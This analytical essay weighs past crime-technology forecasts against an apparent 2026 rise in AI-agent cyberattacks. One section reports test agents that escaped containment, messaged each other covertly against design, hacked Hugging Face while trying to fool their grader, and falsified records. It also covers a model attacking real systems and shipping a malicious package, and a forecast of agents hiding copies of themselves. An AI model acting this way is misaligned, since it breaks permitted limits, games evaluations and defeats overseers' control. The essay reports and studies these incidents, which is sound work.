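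The forecasters' main mistake in 2024 was to think that attackers would need good private data to train their own models, but the Chinese group used a commercial model that anyone could buy. The NCSC had also rated AI's help in moving through a network after a break-in as minimal for the most capable states and nil for beginners. Twenty months later, if Anthropic's account is accurate, Claude was moving through networks with little direction.

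The agency did better in May 2025. It expected attackers to exploit known weaknesses faster, and thought that capable open models would probably make attack tools easier to build. It also warned that technical surprise was likely. Its judgement that advanced attacks would need skilled people until 2027 already looks doubtful. But that judgement left a 25–35% chance of an advanced attack without them, so one before 2027 would not show that the agency was badly calibrated.

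Even if the newest forecasts come true, that may not be much evidence that AI helps attacks succeed. Horne said in June that the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in a year. With that many incidents and attackers routinely using AI, at least one ransomware attack is likely to involve some AI-written code, even if the code makes no difference to the result. A count of attacks that would have failed without AI would be a much better test, but much harder to obtain.

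In November, Horne said there was a "real prospect" that Britain would soon have more incidents than ever before. He gave no number, and "real prospect" isn't one of the defined phrases on the agency's probability scale. The agency's annual reviews cover September to August, so the next full-year figure that could test the claim won't come until autumn 2027.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the warning of "months"

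In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company feared misuse and gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* observed that such announcements had fuelled speculation about attacks without human involvement.

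According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year, and that spring's models then exceeded that pace. AISI did not know whether the faster progress was a new trend or a single jump.

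On 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears about Mythos Preview looked exaggerated a month after its release. But Anthropic had kept the model from the public, so even the most worried observers should have expected a quiet month.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, gave a more careful answer by separating the skill of finding software flaws from the skill of writing code to exploit them. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, either because they compared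 GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview or because many of the tests were too easy to show a difference.

The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws reached 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. That could reflect a better model, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100m in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily checked software that people had already scanned with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer of curl saw no sign that the model outperformed the earlier tools. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype.

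On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It predicted that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." It gave no probabilities and no way to measure the transformation, so nobody can score the prediction strictly. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* read it as a more specific claim, that the abilities AI companies were trying to restrict would be broadly available to the public within the year.

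Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought that the agencies had given up keeping such abilities away from attackers. As his title suggests, he saw models that anyone can download as a bigger problem than one company's restricted release. Events that autumn largely fit his view.

Over the summer, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real organisations' systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that in most cases the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. These incidents showed that models could get into real systems as well as laboratory copies, though they were not criminal attacks.

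Martin's article appeared on 22 September, three months after the joint warning. Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The article also explained why one might follow. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the break-in either works or doesn't. A defender's agent has no such signal and acts on systems that people are using, so a mistaken fix can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Six weeks later, the NCSC's annual report predicted that defenders would keep the structural advantage because they control the systems under attack. The two views are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders catch up, which is roughly what Chismon expected.

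### The rise since September

Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November experts still had not observed a rise in attacks to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

Both statements can be true, because software makers were fixing flaws that AI had newly discovered, while the attackers were using weaknesses that were already known. Agencies also learn about attacks late, since victims have to notice and report a break-in before anyone can look for signs of an agent. Agencies could easily have been unaware on the 22nd of a rise that began in September.

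*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that attackers were adapting software that security professionals had written to test clients' defences. They combined it with cheap open models or illegally bought access to commercial ones. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses and said the tools gave attackers no new kind of capability, but it described "an uplift in capability" because the agents worked quickly, tried everything and cost little to run. The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks that the agency had seen.

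The security company CrowdStrike was also tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). One attacker gave an agent the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found a way in within 90 minutes. The attackers often used older open models, such as DeepSeek's.

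The FBI also warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the adapted testing tools. Attackers had reportedly used the tool against the European Commission in October. On 5 December the bureau reported that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

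These reports are good evidence of adoption. The best evidence of capability is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. The two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network. The December test favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

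GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. If a real attack cost the same, a gang that took $30,000 from each paying victim, as the SamSam gang did, would break even if about one attempt in 180 paid off. Real gangs would also have to pay for negotiation and money laundering, which the simulation left out. But at that price, many victims whom a human attacker would have ignored become worth attacking.

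There is much less evidence of harm. Johnson reports that victims suffered effects ranging from outages to attackers taking over their systems, but does not say how many suffered either. The only large official count comes from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Investigators suspected AI in many of the cases. Japan is not one of the five countries behind the June warning and counts breaches for its own purposes, so its figures give the British finding some independent support.

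American policymakers were worried that autumn about outages that seemed to result partly from organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. A simple count of outages would wrongly attribute some of these to attackers.

### Who counts an attack as AI-assisted

There is no agreed definition of an AI-assisted attack. Suppose a country has 100 break-ins in a month. In five, an agent found the way in. In 40 more, the attacker used a chatbot to write an email or tidy some code, and the rest involved no AI. AI-assisted attacks are then 5% of the total on a strict definition and 45% on a loose one. If gangs that have used AI at some point carried out 80 of the 100, the withdrawn MIT paper's method would put the share at 80%.

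The NCSC's November finding is more informative than the earlier claims because it concerns agents that search for weaknesses and attack them, which is close to the strict definition. But the agency did not quantify "marked", and Brito and Watkins's 2011 complaint that officials gave the public no verifiable evidence applies here too. The NCSC also announced £130m of new AI defence projects that month, which gave it a reason to emphasise the threat. However, an agency that wanted to exaggerate the danger would hardly have said that ordinary precautions prevent nearly all of it.

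Better detection probably explains some of the rise. Once investigators know what an agent's activity looks like, they will label some incidents as AI-assisted that they would previously have attributed to a person, which raises the count without any increase in attacks. Victims are also more likely to notice an agent that tries every possible way in than a careful human intruder. If attackers switched from quiet methods to noisy ones, reports could rise even if the number of successful break-ins stayed the same.

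Better detection probably doesn't explain all of the increase in reported breaches. For it to account for the Japanese figures alone, fewer than about one breach in eight would have to have been detected in the spring, and almost every breach by October. A more serious doubt is that one break-in at a supplier can lead hundreds of its customers to file separate reports, and two weeks of figures aren't enough to tell this apart from hundreds of separate attacks. The British, American and Japanese accounts all place the change in the same few weeks, which makes a real increase likely, but its size is still uncertain.

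### Earlier claims and the autumn's evidence

Academic researchers have had little time to study the autumn's attacks, and most of the public evidence has come from government agencies and companies that sell security products. The rise in attacks is still a test of what criminologists and other sceptics said before it.

The attacks in autumn 2026 contradict the expectation that agents would stay experimental. Lyne and MacColl had expected ransomware gangs to do little more than experiment with agents unless their existing methods became much less profitable. Falling ransom payments may have met that condition, so the attacks are stronger evidence against their forecast than against their reasoning. Hughes and colleagues limited their advice not to panic to evidence up to mid-2026, but it would have been wrong as a forecast for the rest of the year. Their argument that a useful tool would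 create a visible market on criminal forums also looks weaker, because attackers could get the testing software and the open models without buying anything from other criminals.

Tentler's doubt that attackers could get so much out of these models looks even less justified after the Argentine case. Beaumont's point has held up, since a year later the NCSC was still finding no new weaknesses. But this was less reassuring than it sounded, because many organisations had left known flaws unfixed for years and had been partly protected by the time it took a person to find each one.

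Public concern in the spring centred on the wrong source of attacks, Mythos Preview, a restricted model from one American company. The attackers the NCSC described used cheap models that anyone could download, or commercial ones through illegal resellers. Restricting the strongest models may still have prevented worse attacks, but it could not prevent these, which needed only older models and persistence.

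The claim that AI would turn beginners into capable hackers remains unproven. The attacker in Argentina needed to give only simple instructions, but an expert might give the same ones to save time. Officials have said much more about the attackers' tools than about the attackers, and the FBI's mention of state-sponsored groups suggests that at least some attackers were already skilled.

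## What the cases share and what they imply for AI misuse forecasts

The eight cases vary, and few fit the familiar pattern of a false alarm. The table gives the main forecast in each case and what happened.

| Forecast | Source | Predicted size and date | Outcome | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Michelangelo virus will wipe PCs | John McAfee and others, 1992 | up to five million PCs on 6 March 1992 | perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 PCs | false alarm |
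| Cybercrime costs Britain dearly, mainly through stolen company secrets | Detica and the Cabinet Office, 2011 | £27bn a year | no sound basis for the espionage figures; ordinary fraud became widespread | misdirected |
| Terrorists or hostile states will cause a "cyber Pearl Harbor" | Leon Panetta and others, 1991 onwards | mass deaths and huge blackouts, no date | short local blackouts in Ukraine; ransomware grew instead | false alarm so far, and ransomware a miss |
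| The dark web will put drug sales and hired killers beyond police control | politicians and journalists, 2011 onwards | none | a small share of the drug trade; most retail sales online moved to ordinary apps | false alarm on size, misdirected on place |
| Terrorists will use a weapon of mass destruction, probably biological | Graham and Talent's commission, 2008 | more likely than not by the end of 2013 | no such attack caused mass deaths | false alarm; undated versions still open |
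| Deepfakes will swing elections | law professors, senators and others, 2018 onwards | none | little measured effect on votes; mass sexual abuse of women and girls | misdirected |
| Chatbots will turn beginners into hackers | security companies and journalists, 2022 onwards | none | no clear sign of it on criminal forums by mid-2026 | false alarm so far |
| AI will transform cyberattacks within months | Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | "months", no size | a marked rise from September, with the damage uncounted | possible hit, too early to score |

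Only McAfee, Detica and the commission gave both a quantity and a time period. Anyone can check those three claims, but judgments of the others depend partly on how generously the checker reads them.

### Patterns and their exceptions

People with something to sell supplied several of the numbers, including McAfee's, Detica's and the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware. But the academic Klaus Brunnstein's 1992 estimate was worse than McAfee's, and Deeptrace, which sold deepfake detection, was right in 2019 about what most deepfakes were. Knowing who profits from a figure helps in deciding which figures to check first, but doesn't show which way a figure is wrong.

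A more common error was to assume that criminals would use whatever a technology made possible, and people with nothing to sell made it too. Chatbots could write malicious code, but beginners got little from it. Developers built a market that the police could not seize, and drug dealers ignored it. Two cryptographers published an extortion method in 1996, but criminals took 17 years to make much use of it.

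AI agents broke this pattern. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that relied on an agent, and by the following September attackers were using agents widely enough for British officials to notice. They had little left to build because they could adapt software that security professionals had written for testing. The delay between a demonstration and its criminal use seems to depend on how much work remains, so a long delay in one case is weak evidence of a long delay in the next.

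Many warnings also named the wrong victims, usually powerful ones. Officials worried about governments, power grids, election campaigns and company secrets, while the documented harm fell largely on defrauded individuals, hospital patients and teenage girls. One likely reason is that governments ask their own experts for forecasts, and those experts spend their careers protecting governments. McAfee's warning about Michelangelo is an exception, since it identified the victims correctly and was wrong only about their number.

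Several harms stayed small for years, then grew quickly once a constraint was removed. Viruses spread slowly until email replaced the floppy disk. Ransomware earned little until gangs could collect large payments from companies in cryptocurrency. People who wanted fake sexual images had to find a specialist service until X gave all its users a tool for making them. Dark web drug sales, by contrast, grew sixfold in little more than a year on Silk Road but were still a tiny part of the drug trade a decade later. Early growth, whether slow or fast, is therefore a poor guide to how large a harm will become.

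### What the record leaves out

Most of these cases are well known because somebody called them panics, so they make warnings look less reliable than they are. Warnings that come true tend to become ordinary knowledge. In 1995, IBM researchers correctly wrote that the internet could make viruses much worse, but their warning isn't remembered as a scare.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people issued 60 warnings about new kinds of crime, and half came true. Later writers cite half of the 30 false alarms as famous panics, but mention only a tenth of the 30 accurate warnings. Their collection then holds 15 false alarms and three accurate warnings, so one in six came true, compared with one in two of all the warnings.

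Warnings that prevent the harm they predict bias the record in the same direction. Researchers can partly repeat for AI the Y2K sceptics' comparison of cases with and without precautions. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, while other developers released models that anyone could download, and the autumn's attackers used the downloadable ones or bought illegal access to commercial models. That fits with the restriction having worked, but those models were also cheap, which would have attracted attackers anyway.

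The sceptics also made mistakes. Economists underrated ransomware, Lawson understated the deaths from the 2003 blackout, and Lyne and MacColl expected gangs to do no more than experiment with AI agents. The economists and Lyne and MacColl went wrong for the same reason. They reasoned from whatever was limiting offenders at the time, and they were right for as long as that limit lasted. The sceptical method is therefore reliable for forecasts of a year or two in a stable market, but much less so when a new technology might remove the limit.

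### Claims that nothing can refute

There is also a bias that favours people who give warnings. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, notes that breaking into a system shows it is insecure, but nothing can show that it is secure, because an attack may still come. A claim that something will happen therefore can't be proved false unless it names a period. If an expert says that criminals will guess a six-character bank password, the expert can't be proved wrong, however many years pass without it happening. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident.

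Replacing "will" with "can" doesn't help, because saying that a bad outcome can happen means only that nothing has made it impossible. Security advisers often move from "can" to "will" without noticing, because they assume computer attacks take so few resources that somebody is bound to try them.

Herley is mainly concerned with how this affects precautions. A newly discovered attack is a reason to add a rule, but no observation is a reason to drop one, so the rules accumulate. Someone who followed the advice to use a different password of modest strength for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. To avoid this, an adviser must say when a precaution should make a visible difference, and then check whether it does.

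He grants that finding no difference may prove little. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to watch millions of people for several years to see whether a defence works. Biological weapons pose an extreme version of the same problem.

An undated warning can come true or remain pending, but it can't be proved wrong, whereas a single serious incident can refute a claim that a threat is minor. A record that leaves out pending warnings therefore makes the people who give warnings look more accurate than they are. Choosing famous panics as cases has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

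### A worked estimate

Even a poor record can supply a rough starting probability, though the numbers here are illustrative. Excluding the two cases about chatbots and agents, since AI misuse is what is being forecast, leaves six. If a hit means that the technology went on to cause serious harm, whoever the victims were, deepfakes are the only hit, which gives a rate of one in six.

With so few cases, the raw rate of 17% is a shaky guide, and a record of no hits in six would not justify a forecast of zero. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician, deals with this by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary failure:

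(1 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 25%

The rule follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every possible hit rate is equally likely.

The forecaster then adjusts for evidence about the present. Suppose that reports like those from Britain, the United States and Japan in autumn 2026 would appear 80% of the time if a serious wave of AI-assisted crime had begun, and 20% of the time in a false alarm. The starting probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Because the reports are four times as likely in a real wave, the forecaster multiplies those odds by four, which gives 4 to 3, or a probability of about 57%.

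The answer depends heavily on what counts as a correct forecast. The deepfake forecasts fail if the predicted harm itself must occur. A looser standard could accept the cyber Pearl Harbor warnings, because NotPetya and ransomware did enormous damage, and even Detica's, because cybercrime turned out to be a large share of property crime.

| Cases counted as hits | Starting probability | After the evidence |
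| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 12.5% | 36% |
| deepfakes | 25% | 57% |
| deepfakes, cyber Pearl Harbor | 37.5% | 71% |
| deepfakes, cyber Pearl Harbor, Detica | 50% | 80% |

Reclassifying a single case would lower the final figure of 57% by 21 points or raise it by 14. The factor of four is just as uncertain, and a factor of two would give 40%. Britain and the US share intelligence, so their reports are not independent. A forecaster who still treated the British, American and Japanese reports as three separate pieces of evidence, each with a factor of four, would reach 96%.

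Six cases also leave a wide margin of error. Under Laplace's assumption, one hit in six is compatible with a true hit rate from about 4% to 58%. Updating on the new evidence shifts that range to roughly 15% to 85%. The calculation can't settle whether a wave has begun, but using it requires people who disagree to say whether they are arguing about the old cases or the new evidence.

### Whose interests a warning serves

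Many critics of the AI industry would object to starting with the warnings, because they think companies promote claims about dangerous AI to make their products look powerful. Vinsel calls this criti-hype. Vice expressed the same suspicion, saying that technologies could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

Hughes and colleagues apply the idea to existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its future. They argue that talk of godlike machines benefits companies by attracting investors and by encouraging regulation that only large firms can afford to comply with. They call scenarios in which an AI system breaks out and seizes infrastructure "effectively science fiction". Their own extreme scenario is a "crime gang in a box" that largely runs itself. They gave it a deliberately pompous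 name, Stand-Alone Complex, after a Japanese animated series, to signal how much science fiction shapes fears about AI. In their milder scenario, chatbots help with coding and little else changes. They called it "vibercrime", a faintly ridiculous name meant to stress how low-rent much cybercrime is.

The standard reply is that having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. A tobacco company's rival may profit from saying that cigarettes cause cancer, but they do cause cancer. Suppose, as in the calibration example, that a company has a 90% chance of announcing that its model is dangerous whether or not it is. This self-serving warning is evidence neither for nor against the danger, because it is equally likely in both cases.

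The criti-hype argument is a good reason to discount what companies say about themselves, but not to treat their claims as refuted. Hughes and colleagues come close to making that mistake about existential risk. Their forum data concern small-scale offenders and have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape its developer's control. The most useful evidence on that question is what companies admit against their own interests and what outsiders can check, and the tests of 2026 provided some of both.

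### Test models that entered real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, on computers it had tried to cut off from the internet. Some of the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in before anyone knew the source. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* quotes Hugging Face's description of an intrusion "driven, entirely, by an autonomous AI agent system". According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week later.

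OpenAI let three outsiders from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete. Their written reasoning shows they were mostly looking for a way to fool the program that graded them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the check they were trying to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the effort gained them nothing.

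The outsiders worked at OpenAI for only six days, mainly on one week of the incident, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. But they took no payment, read unredacted records, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. A setup mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that they were not. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mostly in the test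 setup.

Six weeks later Anthropic changed its mind. It had found a fourth incident, and further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5, the model behind the software package, still attacked when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic had relied on the model's own statements, and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on that basis.

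Another incident involved no misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

#### Marketing, or a failure of containment

The disclosures don't look much like boasting, though some observers took them that way. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's mocking paraphrase of Anthropic's message: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." But Anthropic said that Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, which a company would have little reason to boast about, and its second account was more damaging than its first. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed training its most advanced models. A company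 might still welcome the impression of power, but these disclosures were damaging ways to create it.

McKerchar makes a better objection in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos. He sees the incidents as containment failures whose outcome still depends on the security basics of the past three decades. That is largely right for Anthropic's four cases, because a properly isolated machine would have prevented all of them. It also fits part of OpenAI's account, which describes a kind of failure familiar from accidents in many industries. In late May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but the managers who handled a related outage in July did not know the board existed.

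But containment can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under identical conditions. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The models' output usually identified the copy as a simulation, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

The base rate for these incidents depends on the denominator. Six of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first review entered outside systems, about one in 23,500, but that rate measures how often a test went wrong by accident. The 80% figure, which measures what one model did once it was in a tempting situation, is more relevant to misuse because a criminal would create that situation on purpose.

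The incidents are not crimes like those in the other cases, because no offender was involved and the agents were trying to cheat on a test. But they weaken the claim that break-outs are science fiction. There was evidence of milder versions before July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May in which agents inside four AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them by escaping their test environments. None of this shows that AI will take over infrastructure, let alone that it threatens human survival.

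Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the danger is much closer than that suggests. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had got wrong beforehand, including the number of agents and their attempts to falsify their own records. Compared with the typical cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company.

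Her list of errors is good evidence because she already took such risks seriously and still underestimated this one. The forecast is harder to use. It has a deadline, around the end of February 2027, but it is about what agents will be capable of, so Herley's objection to claims about what "can" happen applies. If no company reports a hidden copy by then, the agents may have been unable to make one, unwilling to, or successful at hiding it. A company could test the claim by challenging a model to hide in a copy of the company's network while staff search for it.

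### Normal technology or a break with the past

The six older cases are useful for forecasting AI misuse only if AI is similar enough to the technologies they involved. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They mean that it is a tool people can stay in control of, and that it will change society over decades, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly however quickly the models improve. They want most defences against misuse placed outside the model. A chatbot can't detect whether the polite email it is writing will go to a colleague or a fraud victim, but a mail filter or a bank may be able to.

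The record supports the criminologists and security economists on several points. Chatbots did not turn beginners into hackers, and deepfakes did not decide elections. Novices with AI did only modestly better at laboratory tasks than novices without it. The NCSC found that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly everything in the autumn's attacks.

But part of the argument for slow change doesn't apply to criminals. A hospital takes years to adopt new software because of regulators, contracts and the fear of harming patients, and an extortion gang has none of these constraints. Hughes and colleagues argue instead that small-time offenders are slow to adopt new tools because they lack money for experiments and mostly copy what already works. That reason no longer applies when someone else pays for the experiment and publishes the result, as happened with the security-testing software.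 The delay can also be very short when a company puts a capability directly into a popular product, as when millions of the Grok images appeared within days.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, considers the essay seriously flawed and thinks it is popular mainly because people find it comforting to believe in safety. Vinsel makes the reverse argument about criti-hype, suspecting that people believe in danger because it sells. Neither suspicion is evidence about who is right.

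A better reason to expect a break with the past is that AI agents may remove several obstacles at once. Bitcoin, by contrast, made ransoms easy to collect but did not help gangs find victims. So far there is evidence that agents can handle the break-in and some of the sorting of stolen files, but little evidence that they can handle the rest of a ransom operation.

Hughes and colleagues predicted that new criminal markets would probably emerge once ordinary companies had successfully put agents to work. This forecast separates the two views fairly well. Software companies adopted coding agents in large numbers in early 2026, and attacks by agents rose that September, about as the normal-technology view would predict if the delay were months instead of decades. The part about markets has not come true, since the attackers seem to have taken most of their tools from legitimate sources.

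### How recent forecasts have scored

Some forecasts of AI misuse are now old enough to check. The International AI Safety Report, which a large international group of experts writes for governments, judged in early 2026 that "autonomous attacks remain limited". According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the report's reason was that AI systems lost track of what they were doing during long attacks and could not recover from simple errors. That judgment was about the present, and it may have been true then. In April a model completed a multi-stage attack on a simulated network, and in July the OpenAI agents kept up an attack on a real company for days.

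| Forecast | Source | Result by early December 2026 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27% of novices with AI will complete the core laboratory tasks, and 12% without it | biologists and skilled forecasters, 2025 | 5.2% and 6.6% | far too high |
| AI will help push US fraud losses to between $22bn and $40bn by 2027 | Deloitte, 2024 | total on course; AI in about 4% of reported losses | total reasonable, cause doubtful |
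| 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026 | Europol, 2022 | about half of new English-language articles; no overall measure | probably too high |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027 | NCSC, 2025 | achieved in simulation | probably too low |
| Long autonomous attacks are beyond current AI | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | overtaken within months | out of date quickly |
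| Ransomware gangs will only experiment with agents | Lyne and MacColl, 2026 | marked rise in attacks by agents | probably too low |

The experts expected too much of AI on tasks limited by something other than computer work, such as a novice's skill at a laboratory bench, and too little on tasks done entirely on a computer, such as breaking into a network. Six forecasts are too few to prove a rule, and their selection is open to the same objections as that of the eight cases. But the pattern has a plausible cause, since AI developers can cheaply train a model on tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as break-ins.

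Where forecasters state probabilities, a checker can compute a Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Three of the NCSC's forecasts look settled. The agency gave about 30%, the middle of its stated range, to advanced use of AI by attackers before 2025, which apparently did not happen. It gave at least 95% to more attacks on known flaws and about 85%, again the middle of a range, to more groups gaining the ability to break in, and both now seem to be happening. The scores are 0.09, 0.0025 and 0.0225, an average of about 0.04.

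That average is excellent, but two of the three forecasts were fairly safe, and much of the evidence that they came true comes from the NCSC itself. The average also leaves out the agency's January 2024 forecast, which gave at least a 95% chance that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. Serious incidents rose, but nobody knows whether AI was the cause. If it was not, that forecast scores 0.90 and the average of the four becomes 0.25, the same as giving every forecast a 50% chance.

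### Forecasting marginal risk

Nearly all the other forecasts have the same problem as the NCSC's. A count of attacks that involved AI doesn't measure marginal risk. Suppose a country would have had 1,000 serious ransomware attacks in a year without AI. With AI it has 1,100, and the attackers used AI in 600 of them. A forecast that AI would feature in most attacks would be right, even though AI added only 100 attacks, or 10%. If defenders' AI tools also stopped 150 attacks, the total would be 950, fewer than without AI, but AI could still feature in most of them.

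Only the forecast about novices in the laboratory had a comparison group, so it is the only one in the table for which researchers could measure what AI added. Nobody can randomly assign criminals to work without AI, but researchers could make cruder comparisons by recording, for each break-in they investigate, whether the attacker used a known flaw and how long it had gone unfixed. If AI agents are adding victims, small organisations with old flaws should make up a growing share, because human attackers had rarely found them worth attacking. If attackers have merely switched tools, the mix of victims should stay much the same.

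The baseline matters too, because small increases between releases add up. If each model makes a given crime 10% easier than its predecessor did, ten releases make it about 2.6 times as easy. Forecasters would do better to keep one fixed baseline, such as what offenders could do with ordinary software in 2022.

All of the harm from the incidents during testing was marginal, meaning it would not have happened without the agents, because no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target that July.
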